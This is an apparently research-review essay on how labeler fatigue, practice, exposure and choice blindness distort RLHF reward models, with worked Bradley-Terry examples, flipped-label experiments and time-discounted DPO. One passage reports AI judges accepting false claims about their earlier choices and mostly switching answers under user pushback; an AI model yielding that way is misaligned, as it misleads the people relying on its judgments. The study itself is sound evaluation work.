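One participant compared two responses to a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star. They chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed them the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and they praised it as specific and accurate.

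Such clear cases are a minority. More explanations fit the original choice than the swapped one, which suggests that many participants remembered what they had chosen and wrote about that without reading the page closely. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said so, and nine people who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterward. Some may have noticed a swap and assumed it was a technical fault. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so the responses in many pairs may have been nearly equal in quality, which would give participants little reason to remember which one they chose.

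Wu did not ask participants to compare the same pairs again, so the experiment can't show whether unnoticed swaps changed what they preferred. It also doesn't show that ordinary labels are wrong, because a labeling platform records the choice before anyone could swap it. The findings do cast doubt on using written explanations to check labels, since people can give plausible reasons for a choice they never made.

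Earlier studies did look for lasting changes. In a later experiment with faces, participants chose between the same pairs a second time. They became more likely to choose a face they had first rejected if the experimenters had told them it was the one they chose, and they also rated it more attractive. Wu cites another study in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

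Chen and Risen's objection is much weaker here. If preferences were fixed, the first choice would be evidence that the person prefers the chosen face, so later ratings should favor it. Instead, the swap shifted preferences toward the rejected face. People's false beliefs about what they had chosen seem to have influenced what they liked.

A labeler's arbitrary choice might likewise create a real preference, which would be another way for answers that began arbitrarily to become consistent. But this evidence comes from faces and political views, not AI responses, and a labeler who sees hundreds of pairs may forget each choice too quickly for it to have this effect.

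Wu's paper also includes experiments with reward models trained on deliberately corrupted labels and with fifteen AI judges. Each judge compared 200 pairs of responses and was then told, without pressure, that it had preferred the other response. Nine judges accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The judges could still see their first answer, so they only had to reread it to catch the error. When that answer gave a choice without reasons, four judges accepted the false claim significantly more often. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

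Most judges changed their choice when the user openly disagreed. Among the thirteen judges for which Wu had clean data, the median judge switched 91% of the time when the user correctly named the judge's choice but urged it to reconsider. An AI judge that handles each comparison in a new conversation has no earlier choice to keep or change.

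## What a single fixed reward model learns from shifting labels

Fatigue, practice, order and exposure could each change which response a labeler prefers. The standard method still gives each response a single reward, so it combines labels from all the states the labeler passed through. That reward depends on how often each state occurred and which pairs the labeler compared in it.

### Labels from two states

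Suppose response A is accurate and response B is better written. A labeler chooses A with probability 0.8 when fresh and 0.4 when tired. If half the labels come from each state, A wins 60% of the comparisons.

| | Chance of choosing A | Reward difference, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labeler | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Tired labeler | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| Fit to an even mix of labels | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Average of the two reward differences | 0.62 | 0.49 |

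The fitted reward difference of 0.41 does not match the difference in either state. It also differs from the average of the two, because the fit averages the probabilities before converting the result to a reward difference.

The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so a very strong preference raises the average probability of a choice hardly more than a fairly strong one. The fit can therefore reverse the order of the average rewards. Suppose A's reward is 4 higher than B's for the quarter of comparisons made while the labeler is fresh, and 1 lower for the rest. A's reward is 0.25 higher on average, but the labeler chooses A in only 45% of the comparisons, so the fitted model scores B higher by 0.21.

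The same thing happens with more than two responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when the data omit something that affects choices, the standard method ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival the voter ranks lower. Here, the labeler's states act as the voters, and a response's score is its average probability of winning against the other responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that this result assumes unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model. Real datasets have few comparisons per prompt, so it is harder to tell which rule the learned ranking follows.

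A developer may accept a reward model that treats labels as votes when different people disagree, but this is harder to defend when one labeler's preferences change with fatigue, because a longer work shift means more of the votes are cast while the labeler is tired.

Mixing states can also produce choices that no single set of rewards explains. Suppose a fresh labeler gives A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and a tired one picks at random. In an even mix, the log-odds are 0.80 for A over B and 0.80 for B over C. With a single set of rewards, the log-odds for A over C would be the sum of these, 1.60, but they are only 1.05. Shifting states are therefore another possible cause of the inconsistent circles that Xing found in votes from Chatbot Arena.

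*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) studies the same arithmetic for labelers with different tastes. In its simulations, every choice came from a new labeler. The error in the Bradley-Terry estimate of the average preference fell, then leveled off however many choices were added. The distortion was small in a real dataset, in which 98 people chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. The pooled estimate had a similarity of about 0.994 to the average of the individual estimates, where 1 is a perfect match.

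They address this by recording how long each choice takes, because in their model people choose faster when their preference is stronger. This raised the similarity to 0.998. The method assumes that everyone is equally cautious, but the researchers acknowledge that caution may vary over time. A labeler who simply got faster with practice would appear to have developed stronger preferences.

### When each state sees different pairs

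So far, the labeler has compared the same pair in both states. The errors can be much larger when the labeler compares some pairs only while fresh and others only while tired. In the next example, A and C are equally good in both states, and only B's standing changes.

| Response | Reward when fresh | Reward when tired | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

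The labeler compares A with B only while fresh and B with C only while tired, choosing A over B and B over C 73% of the time each. The fitted reward model therefore scores A one unit above B and B one unit above C, and predicts that the labeler would choose A over C 88% of the time. The true figure is 50%, whether the labeler is fresh or tired.

Nothing in the data contradicts this fit, because it reproduces both observed probabilities exactly and there are no comparisons of A with C that could reveal a cycle. More comparisons of the same two pairs would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

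Comparing A with C directly would expose the contradiction, but the fit would still be wrong. If a third of the comparisons were between A and C, and these split evenly, the best compromise among the three pairs would put A 0.63 above C and predict that A wins 65% of the time. If the labeler had instead judged each pair equally often in both states, every pair would have split evenly and the fitted rewards would all have been equal.

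Pukdee and colleagues measured how such an error changes with more data. They trained networks on simulated comparisons that no set of rewards could match. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. With comparisons that did follow a Bradley-Terry model, it fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points, so more data didn't close the gap between the two cases.

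### When newer outputs get later labels

Developers often collect comparisons in rounds, which can unintentionally link a labeler's state to the pairs they compare. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using newer versions of the model to write the responses in later batches. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar cycle, in which each round's reward model learns from all the comparisons available so far.

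The practice continues in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a Meta chat model developed between January 2024 and September 2025. Over these versions, the questions annotators answered about response quality changed as developers added features and found new faults.

In a project like these, A, B and C could come from three successive versions. Suppose versions 1 and 3 write detailed answers and version 2 writes brief ones. The labelers like detail at first, so they prefer version 1 to version 2. Months later they have tired of it, and they prefer version 2 to version 3. The pooled fit puts version 1 far above version 3, although the labelers never preferred either to the other.

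A neural network can produce this gap only if its inputs distinguish the versions. If length were the only difference it could detect, the two results would cancel, since labelers preferred more detail once and less detail once. But successive versions usually differ in many small ways, such as the phrases they use most often, and training could attach a high reward to phrases typical of version 1.

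Even a clear trend in the labels can be hard to interpret. In the Llama 2 data, the share of pairs that labelers rated as nearly equal rose sharply over the 14 batches. Meta attributes this to improvements in the models, because two good responses are harder to tell apart. But the labelers had also gained experience, new ones had joined, and the conversations had become longer. Labelers who grew more cautious or less attentive would produce the same trend.

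Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for drift that remains after controlling for the model version. This works if labelers judge the same version at different times. If each version appears in only one period, the adjustment removes any drift along with the differences between versions.

Chatbot Arena offers a way around this problem because some of its models stayed the same for months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors saw two anonymous answers and could pick one, vote for a tie, or vote "both are bad". For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%.

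The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address, so changes in who voted don't fully explain it. But when voters did pick a winner, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the beginning.

This direct evidence about AI outputs is fairly reassuring for reward models. Voters became harder to satisfy, but a standard that rises equally for both responses doesn't change which one a voter prefers. The result doesn't rule out changes in what voters value, because a model can win just as often if it gains on accuracy what it loses on style. The voters were also members of the public who used their own prompts, and those prompts may have changed in ways the researchers' controls missed.

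A developer who judged progress by the share of "both are bad" votes would have wrongly concluded that the models had not improved. The researchers estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Over the same period, the share of "both are bad" votes across the site rose from 19.4% to 20.6%.

Voters were no harsher right after seeing a strong model, which suggests that their standards changed slowly rather than through a brief contrast effect. The speed matters because brief effects are more likely to average out.

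### When more labels help

State effects behave like ordinary noise if they are independent across labelers and occasions and don't change the average choice probability. Otherwise, it matters which kind of data the developer adds.

| Effect on choice probabilities | Adding labelers on the same days | Adding days |
|---|---|---|
| Varies independently around a stable value | Averages out | Averages out |
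| Affects all labelers alike, but varies from day to day around a stable value | Remains | Averages out |
| Pushes in one direction throughout | Remains | Remains |

A single fixed reward model learns the average probability of each choice, which may not match the average reward difference. Suppose A's reward advantage over B is 0.10 for half the labels and 2.10 for the other half, an average of 1.10. Labelers then choose A 71% of the time, and the model fits a difference of about 0.9. The model still ranks A higher, but it underestimates the average advantage by about a fifth, even with unlimited labels.

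Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research to show how much information can be lost when labelers share conditions. If labelers work in groups of n and the correlation between answers within a group is ρ, the effective number of labelers is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 labelers give about as much information as 48 independent ones.

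Collecting more labels does not dilute the effect of distressed workers if they still supply the same share of the labels. If a fraction f of the labels comes from workers in a state that raises their probability of choosing some response by δ, the pooled probability rises by f × δ. For example, if 20% of labels come from workers in a state that adds 15 percentage points, a 50% chance becomes 53%, and the fitted reward difference rises from 0 to 0.12.

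Policy optimization then multiplies the odds of the favored response by exp(0.12/τ), which is 3.3 if τ is 0.1. A genuine reward difference of 0.12 would have the same effect. The danger they describe is that a small push toward one kind of response, such as immediate emotional validation, could recur across a whole class of prompts.

This remains a hypothesis without data. The numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF labelers. Most of the public evidence they cite on strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, where workers see far more disturbing material than in typical comparisons. They show algebraically that pooling would not remove a persistent shift, but labeling data is needed to determine whether one exists.

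### Experiments with flipped labels

Besides testing people with swapped choices, Wu tested how bad labels affect reward models. Wu randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons, then used the data to train reward models from two language models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). Wu tested the reward models on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

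The reward margin is the average amount by which the reward of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one. For DeBERTa, it halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and for Gemma, when 33% were wrong. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward, changed little at first. DeBERTa lost only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and with 30% reversed it still scored above 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

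Reversing a random fraction q of labels changes a choice probability from p to p + q(1 − 2p). With 20% of labels reversed, for example, 75% becomes 65%. As long as q is below one half, the response that labelers usually choose stays above 50%, so random reversals shrink the reward differences without changing their sign. A developer can partly compensate by lowering τ.

Randomly flipping labels still did some harm in practice, because a network trained on finite data doesn't recover the probabilities exactly. The correlation between a response's reward and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

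Wu also used margins to choose which labels to reverse. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed DeBERTa's preferred response in 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins left the signal mostly intact and changed DeBERTa's preferred response in 23% of test pairs. Wu attributes the difference to close pairs contributing disproportionately to what a reward model learns.

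If that is right, labelers whose preferences shift are a particular concern, because a small change in a labeler's state can reverse their usual choice only when the two responses have close rewards. One such reversal may do users little harm in itself, but harm comes when the reward model generalizes from many of them to other responses.

To see whether the damage carries over to a system's outputs, Wu used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks one. For each of 200 prompts, the reward models picked from up to 64 candidates, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. The benefit of more candidates shrank as Wu reversed more labels, and with 50% reversed, the picks were no better than random.

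The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of candidates. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization, but it is unsurprising, because the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of 4 even if all the scores are random. A developer therefore can't use a reward model's own scores to check it. The evaluation is also limited because its scoring model was trained on the same dataset and would share any faults in the original labels.

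Random flips are an imperfect substitute for drift because drift affects some pairs far more than others. If a labeler tires and goes from choosing the more accurate response in a pair 80% of the time to 40%, a researcher would have to flip two thirds of the original labels for that pair to reproduce the change. In a pair where one response is both more accurate and better written, the tired labeler may choose it almost as often as before, so hardly any labels would need flipping. When the flip rate depends on content in this way, the reward model can learn to rank responses in the wrong order.

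Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared the two kinds of flips in simulations where they knew the true preference. They represented this preference as a set of feature weights and measured error as the angle between the true and estimated weights. Standard direct preference optimization (DPO) had an average error of 0.38 with random flips and 0.59 when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. With correct labels, the error was about 0.15 in both designs, so the flips account for the difference.

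Their own method lowers the weight of labels that the fitted model strongly contradicts, and can reverse them. It hardly changed the error with random flips and reduced the error with content-dependent flips only to 0.57. It did much better when the researchers fine-tuned a language model on comparisons with 30% random flips. They used a separate reward model to compare the outputs with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. Standard DPO trained on the flipped labels won 34.5% of the time, and the new method won 55.1%.

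Such a correction relies on most labels being right. If tired labelers supplied most of the labels, the model would fit their labels, and the correction would discount those from rested labelers. If labelers learned to spot factual errors late in a project, the correction could also discount their later, better labels, because these would contradict the many they gave earlier.

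## Reward functions that change with time

A reward model can allow for drift by giving each response a reward that depends on the date. Statisticians developed such models mainly for sports, where teams get stronger and weaker. The model needs no theory of fatigue or practice because it uses time as a proxy for whatever is causing the change. This becomes a problem when the developer has to decide which period's preferences to train on, because the model doesn't show whether labelers were getting tired or becoming more skilled.

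### The dynamic Bradley-Terry model

The dynamic Bradley-Terry model gives response y to prompt x a reward r(x, y, t) at time t. The probability that a labeler chooses A over B at that time is

P(A over B at time t) = σ(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t)).

Within a single period, this is the ordinary model, so unlimited comparisons determine the reward differences for that period. But each period has its own free constant, so adding 5 to every reward in March and subtracting 2 from every reward in April changes no choice probability.

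The comparisons therefore show how the gap between two responses changed, but not which response moved. In *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, Bong, Li and colleagues (2020) set the constants that the comparisons leave undetermined by requiring the rewards to sum to zero at every moment. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −1 in March, and in April labelers like A less but feel the same about B and C. Under this rule, the rewards of B and C would rise in April even though labelers' view of them had not changed.

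| Response | March | April, actual | April, adjusted to sum to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the adjusted figures, B and C each seem to have gained half a point. This doesn't matter when a developer trains a policy on April's rewards, but it would mislead anyone who plotted B's reward over time. If the labelers' consistency β also changes, the scale of the rewards in each period is unknown too.

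Each period also needs comparisons that link all the responses. In an earlier example, a labeler compared A with B only while fresh and B with C only while tired, and the fixed model wrongly scored A two units above C. A dynamic model that treats the two states as separate periods avoids this error, but it can't determine how A and C compare, because neither period links them.

Real data are usually too sparse to fit a separate model for each period. Labelers compare most pairs only once, so most prompts may have no comparisons in a given week. The problem is milder in sports, but Tian, Shi and colleagues point out in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) that one week of National Basketball Association (NBA) games may not link all the teams.

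### What smoothness buys and costs

If preferences change gradually, comparisons from nearby weeks help estimate this week's rewards. To estimate the rewards at time t, Bong and colleagues weight every result by how close it is to t, typically with a bell curve whose width h they call the bandwidth. They then fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the weighted results. A team that missed a round still gets a rating for it, based on the rounds before and after. A bell curve gives every result some weight at every moment, so the results only have to link the teams over the whole period.

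In a simulation of 50 teams over 50 time points, each pair played one game at each point. Fitting each time point separately misplaced a team by 3.75 ranks on average, compared with 2.29 for the smoothed fit.

A wide bandwidth h biases the estimate by mixing in outdated results, while a narrow one leaves few results to work with. Tian and colleagues use a faster method based on the same kind of smoothing. With n items and M comparisons per pair, they show that the error is at most the sum of a noise term proportional to √(1/(nMh)) and a bias term proportional to h². The best bandwidth shrinks in proportion to (nM)^(−1/5).

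Even with the best bandwidth, smoothing needs more data than the fixed model. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes 4 times as many comparisons when rewards are fixed, about 5.7 times as many under the assumptions of Tian and colleagues, and 8 times as many under those of Bong and colleagues, who allow rougher changes.

Tian and colleagues tested their method on ten NBA seasons, using earlier games to predict the winner of each game in the last three seasons. The version that held team strengths fixed was right 59.3% of the time. Smoothing strengths over time with a bandwidth of a tenth of a season raised this to 63.0%, a full season gave 63.8%, and a season and a half gave 61.7%. Elo ratings, a standard system that updates after every game, reached 63.6%. The best bandwidth beat Elo by only about 10 games in 3,690, so the evidence favors letting strengths vary but doesn't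 show which of the two methods is better.

Smoothing can also bring back the false gap between A and C. All comparisons of A with B were made while the labeler was fresh, so weighting them by date leaves A's share of wins at 73%. The same is true of B against C. The smoothed fit therefore puts A two units above C at every moment. The guarantee by Bong and colleagues doesn't cover such cases, because it requires labelers to compare every pair repeatedly throughout the period. Projects that keep replacing old model versions with new ones don't meet that condition.

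### Discounting older comparisons

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies the dynamic model to language models. Its method, non-stationary direct preference optimization, needs a time step t for each comparison and aims to learn the preferences held at the present time step, T.

Like standard DPO, it relies on the link between rewards and the best policy. For the rewards at time T, the best policy π satisfies

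r(x, y, T) = τ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt,

where π₀ is again the starting model and τ the strength of the penalty. The constant cancels in a comparison. Writing h for the difference between the chosen and the rejected response in τ log(π/π₀), the method minimizes

sum of −γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(h).

Without the factor γ^(T − t − 1), this is the standard DPO loss. The factor gives comparisons from the latest step, T − 1, a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by γ for each step further back. With γ = 0.95, the weight halves every 13.5 steps and falls to 8% after 50. A sliding window is a cruder alternative that gives full weight to the most recent steps and drops everything older.

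The method fits one set of rewards to all the comparisons, as if they were all current, and limits the influence of the old ones. It doesn't estimate how the rewards changed. Suppose labelers supply equal numbers of comparisons in each of 100 steps, and choose A over B 80% of the time until a sudden change and 40% of the time after it.

| | Equal weights | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted chance of A if the change came 50 steps ago | 60% | 43% | 40% |
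| Fitted chance of A if the change came 20 steps ago | 72% | 54% | 45% |
| Number of equally weighted steps that would be as precise | 100 | 39 | 19 |

When the change is recent, the rewards fitted with γ = 0.95 still rank the two responses in the wrong order. A lower γ corrects the order but uses the data less efficiently, so the fitted rewards are noisier.

### Drift budgets and the regret bound

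Son and colleagues analyze the method for policies that score responses by a weighted sum of d features. They cap the total distance the weights can move between the first step and the present at a budget B_T. One large change can use as much of the budget as many small ones.

Movement back and forth also adds to the distance. If a labeler tires every afternoon and recovers every night, the distance grows by the same amount each day, even though the labeler's preferences are the same on the last morning as on the first.

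The analysis splits the error in the estimated weights into two parts. Learning error arises because the dataset is finite and choices are noisy. Tracking error arises because labelers made the older choices with different preferences. A lower γ reduces the tracking error, but it also leaves less usable data. To balance the two, the researchers set

γ = 1 − √(B_T/(dT)).

Their simulation, described below, has eight features, and the weights travel a distance of about 3.1 over 100 steps, which gives a γ of about 0.94.

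Regret here is how much less expected reward the trained policy earns than the best policy, judged by present preferences. Son and colleagues derive a regret bound of order d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4) for n comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Comparable methods for fixed rewards achieve a rate of n^(−1/2). With d and the budget B_T fixed, halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with 4 times for those methods.

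The developer has to know the budget B_T in advance, and the bound is useful only if B_T grows slowly. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, B_T grows in proportion to n, and the bound gets larger as data accumulate.

The bound also can't hold for every change that the budget permits. Suppose preferences stay fixed throughout data collection and then shift just after the last comparison. The budget allows this shift, but no label reflects it, so the regret stays the same as the dataset grows, while the stated bound falls to zero. The result is more plausible when drift is spread evenly, because under a fixed budget preferences then change less per step as the number of steps grows.

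The analysis also assumes that the mix of prompts and responses stays the same over time. This excludes labeling projects like Llama 2's, in which labelers compare outputs from newer models as the project goes on.

### Tests on simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested the method only on drift that they created themselves. No labeler in their data changed their mind during collection.

In the simplest test, a formula generated the choices for 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. The formula's weights moved from one set of four features to another between steps 34 and 66. The discounted method correctly predicted more than 80% of the choices at step 101 for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, and standard DPO did worse. A sliding window of 33 steps eventually did about as well as discounting but took longer to train. The window's length matched the period after the drift ended, and a developer with real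 data would have to guess that length.

In the other tests, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. One of these tests used two existing reward models to label 10,000 comparisons. PairRM labeled those before step 51, 66 or 81, and ArmoRM labeled the rest and the 500 test comparisons. The researchers also varied the share of training comparisons on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100%.

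Standard DPO failed when the disagreement was large and the switch came late, because most of its training labels reflected the old preferences. If the switch comes at step 81, the new labels make up only 20% of the data, but discounting with γ = 0.95 gives them 65% of the weight. The discounted method stayed above 50% accuracy in all these settings. The two methods did about equally well when the reward models disagreed on at most 70% of the comparisons.

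A similar test used 15,000 comparisons and switched from a score for helpfulness to a score for safety. The gap between the methods reached 20 percentage points across the two tests with sudden switches. But in the helpfulness test, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch. Developers who suspect drift usually don't know when it happened, so this result shows what discounting can achieve with a well-chosen γ. When the scores changed gradually, discounting was more than 10 points ahead.

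Another test simulated a slow change in public opinion. The researchers took survey questions on global issues and, for the first 33 steps, generated choices from the answers of people in the United States. They then blended in answers from people in Germany, Japan or Brazil, which fully replaced the American answers for the last third of the steps. They kept only responses for which the two countries' choice probabilities differed by at least 0.2. On new questions, the discounted method was right more than 60% of the time and standard DPO about 55%.

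They also added the time step to each prompt and trained with standard DPO. This is the most direct way to make a reward depend on time, since the model could in principle learn different preferences for different steps. It worked barely better than leaving the time step out. One possible reason is that the model had to infer from a number how preferences had changed, then extrapolate to step 101, which it had never seen. The test used a small, older model, so larger ones might make better use of the time step.

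Discounting matched standard DPO on a version of the reward-model test without drift, and the researchers conclude that it does no harm when drift is absent. The result supports this for a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, but discounting still makes the estimates noisier, which should matter more with less data.

In the two tests with reward models, the researchers assigned comparisons to time steps at random, so old and new labels covered the same kinds of responses. When discounting reduced the weight of old labels, newer labels of the same kind could take their place. If the only comparisons of a certain kind are old, giving them less weight does not correct them, and the false gap between A and C remains after discounting, as it does after smoothing.

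### Tracking changes of unknown size

Researchers have used dueling bandits to study how to cope with an unknown amount of drift. A dueling bandit repeatedly picks two of K options, observes which one a person prefers, and tries to avoid showing inferior options. When preferences can change, researchers measure its dynamic regret, which is its total loss over T rounds compared with picking the best option in each round.

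Saha and Gupta (2021) show in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* that if preferences change S times, the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee is of order √(SKT). For gradual drift with total variation V, it is of order (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Their algorithm achieves both rates up to logarithmic factors, but only if the developer knows S or V beforehand. If the developer doesn't know S, the guarantee weakens to S√(KT), which is three times as large when S is nine.

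Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, removed the need to know S. Their algorithm drops options that lose too often but retests them at random times. If every option has been dropped at some point since the last restart, this counts as a change in preferences, and the algorithm restarts. The regret depends only on how often the best option changes, so changes among inferior options add little to it.

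Suk and Agarwal (2023) prove in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* that an algorithm cannot, in general, ignore changes of the best option that are too brief or too small to matter. In their example, a coin flip in every round decides whether a person strongly prefers option 1 to option 3 or the reverse, while option 2 is nearly tied with both. Option 2 is always a safe choice, but the data can't identify it because every comparison comes out 50–50. Any algorithm loses at least T/8 over T rounds in some version of this example. Similarly, a labeler whose standard flips at random from one item to the next would look indifferent.

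Tracking becomes possible if the options have a ranking at each moment and the preferences meet two conditions. The margin of A over B is the probability that the labeler chooses A over B, minus one half. When A beats B and B beats C, A's margin over C must be at least the larger of the other two margins and at most their sum. Bradley-Terry choices always meet these conditions, so a labeler who follows the dynamic model is trackable in this sense.

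These algorithms succeed partly because they choose which pair to compare next, and can include options they had rejected earlier. A developer with a finished dataset can't ask last month's labelers to compare the missing pairs.

### Whether the latest labels are the right ones

Son and colleagues explicitly treat present preferences as the most important. This makes sense for their main examples, in which new information or cultural change alters what people want. A model that will answer questions next year should reflect current opinion rather than an average of current opinion and opinion from three years ago.

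The premise fails when a labeler is tired by the end. The labeler in the earlier example chooses the accurate response A 80% of the time while fresh and 40% while tired. If they tire halfway through a session of 100 comparisons, discounting earlier comparisons with γ = 0.95 lowers the fitted chance of choosing A from 60% to 43%. The correction for drift moves the reward model further from the fresh labeler's preference and makes it score the less accurate response higher.

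Counting time in weeks avoids this but doesn't help with fatigue. If every week contains the same share of labels from tired labelers, A wins 60% of the comparisons in each week, so weighting the weeks differently can't change that.

| Cause of the change | Labels the developer probably wants |
|---|---|
| Public opinion has moved | The latest |
| Labelers have learned to spot errors | The latest |
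| Labelers tire during a session | The earliest in each session |
| Preferences vary with the time of day | An even mix of hours |
| Labelers have grown tired of a model's style | Depends on whether its users will too |

The choice probabilities can be identical in all five cases, so the developer needs other evidence to identify the cause. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same problem for moral judgments, since a person who later answers differently may have changed their mind or may just be inconsistent.

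Son and colleagues note that a developer could use the method to target any moment, not just the present, by giving less weight to comparisons made before and after it. For a labeler who gets tired, that moment could be the start of each session.

Some later work defines time differently. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) makes a user's reward for an item depend on the time period. If periods recur, as mornings do, data from last week's mornings remains useful for predicting this week's, but discounting would give it less weight. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) adds decay over time to preference optimization for multi-turn conversations, where what a user wants may change from one message to the next. It describes itself as the first framework to use such decay in preference optimization, although Son and colleagues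 had already used exponential weights.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a reward model that infers a person's preferences at the time of use, instead of discounting. The model takes a small set of that person's comparisons as input and predicts their next choice without retraining. If the person's preferences change, the developer can supply new comparisons.

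The model can provably remain wrong about some people even with unlimited examples, if the examples contain only choices. It averages the examples and applies a fixed linear rule to the result, but the average is a nonlinear function of the person's true feature weights, and no linear rule can recover those weights for everyone. In the paper's analysis, adding response times, which carry information about preference strength, solves the problem.

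Sun and colleagues prove this only for a transformer with one simplified layer, although they interpret it as a limit of binary choices themselves. Unlimited Bradley-Terry choices do determine the weights if the comparisons vary all the features, so a more flexible model could recover them without response times. Response times are also unreliable when labelers get faster with practice.

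## Reward functions that depend on the labeler's history

Suppose two labelers start work at nine and have each judged forty comparisons by eleven. One has read long technical explanations, and the other has read one-line answers to simple questions. If this reading has changed their preferences, the first might now choose a brief response A over a detailed response B 40% of the time, while the second chooses A 80% of the time. A reward function that depends only on time gives them the same preferences. If they do equal shares of the work, the model fits a 60% chance of choosing A, which is wrong for both. More exact timestamps would not help, and neither would counting items, because both labelers have judged the same number.

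To tell the two apart, a model needs a rule for how each comparison changes the labeler's state:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), pair shown, choice made)

Here t counts a labeler's comparisons. The new state then affects the next choice through the rewards, the consistency β and the side bias b, as in the extended Bradley-Terry formula.

The inputs to f determine which effects the model can describe. If f adds 1 after every comparison, s counts the comparisons, which is enough to model simple fatigue or practice. To model exposure and contrast effects, f must also take the pair shown as input. For the gambler's fallacy and choice-induced preference change, it must take the choice as well. Modeling recovery also requires the time since the last comparison, because otherwise the model would predict that a labeler is just as tired after a night's sleep as before it.

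### A standard that follows what the labeler reads

Suppose a labeler likes responses whose length is close to a standard s, measured in hundreds of words. A response of length ℓ has a reward of −0.5(ℓ − s)². Response A has 100 words and response B has 300, so A's reward minus B's is 4 − 2s. With a standard of 200 words, the labeler chooses each half the time. After every comparison, the standard moves a quarter of the way toward the average length of the two responses shown:

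s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.25 · (average length − s(t))

Two labelers with this rule read the same four pairs of responses. The responses average 100 words in two of the pairs and 300 in the other two. One labeler reads the short pairs first, and the other reads the long pairs first.

| Pairs read | Standard, short pairs first | Chance of choosing A | Standard, long pairs first | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
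| 0 | 200 words | 50% | 200 words | 50% |
| 1 | 175 | 62% | 225 | 38% |
| 2 | 156 | 71% | 244 | 29% |
| 3 | 192 | 54% | 208 | 46% |
| 4 | 219 | 41% | 181 | 59% |

Both labelers have now read the same text but prefer different responses, so the rule produces path dependence. The most recent pair makes up 25% of the current standard, the one before it 19%, and the one before that 14%. If the standard were a plain average of everything the labeler had read, each pair would count equally, and the labeler's preferences would depend on what they had read but not on the order.

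How quickly the labeler's standard shifts also matters. If it moves a quarter of the way with each pair, the starting standard loses 99% of its influence after 16 comparisons, so the effects come and go within about an hour of work. If it moves one hundredth of the way, the starting standard still makes up 37% of the current one after 100 comparisons, and a developer would see slow drift.

Under this rule, the labeler's choice does not affect the standard. Suppose instead that the standard moves toward the chosen response, and the labeler sees A and B twice in a row. They are equally likely to choose either the first time. If they choose A, the standard drops to 175 words and the chance of choosing A again rises to 62%. The chance of repeating B after choosing it first is also 62%. A long run of one choice would raise the chance of repeating it to almost 88%, so the labeler would look more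 consistent the longer they worked, despite starting with no preference.

### Ways to model the state

The simplest way to bring in history is to measure it and add it to the fit. If h is the number of hours since the labeler's last break, the log-odds of choosing A could be

r(x, A) − r(x, B) + c · h · (accuracy of A − accuracy of B).

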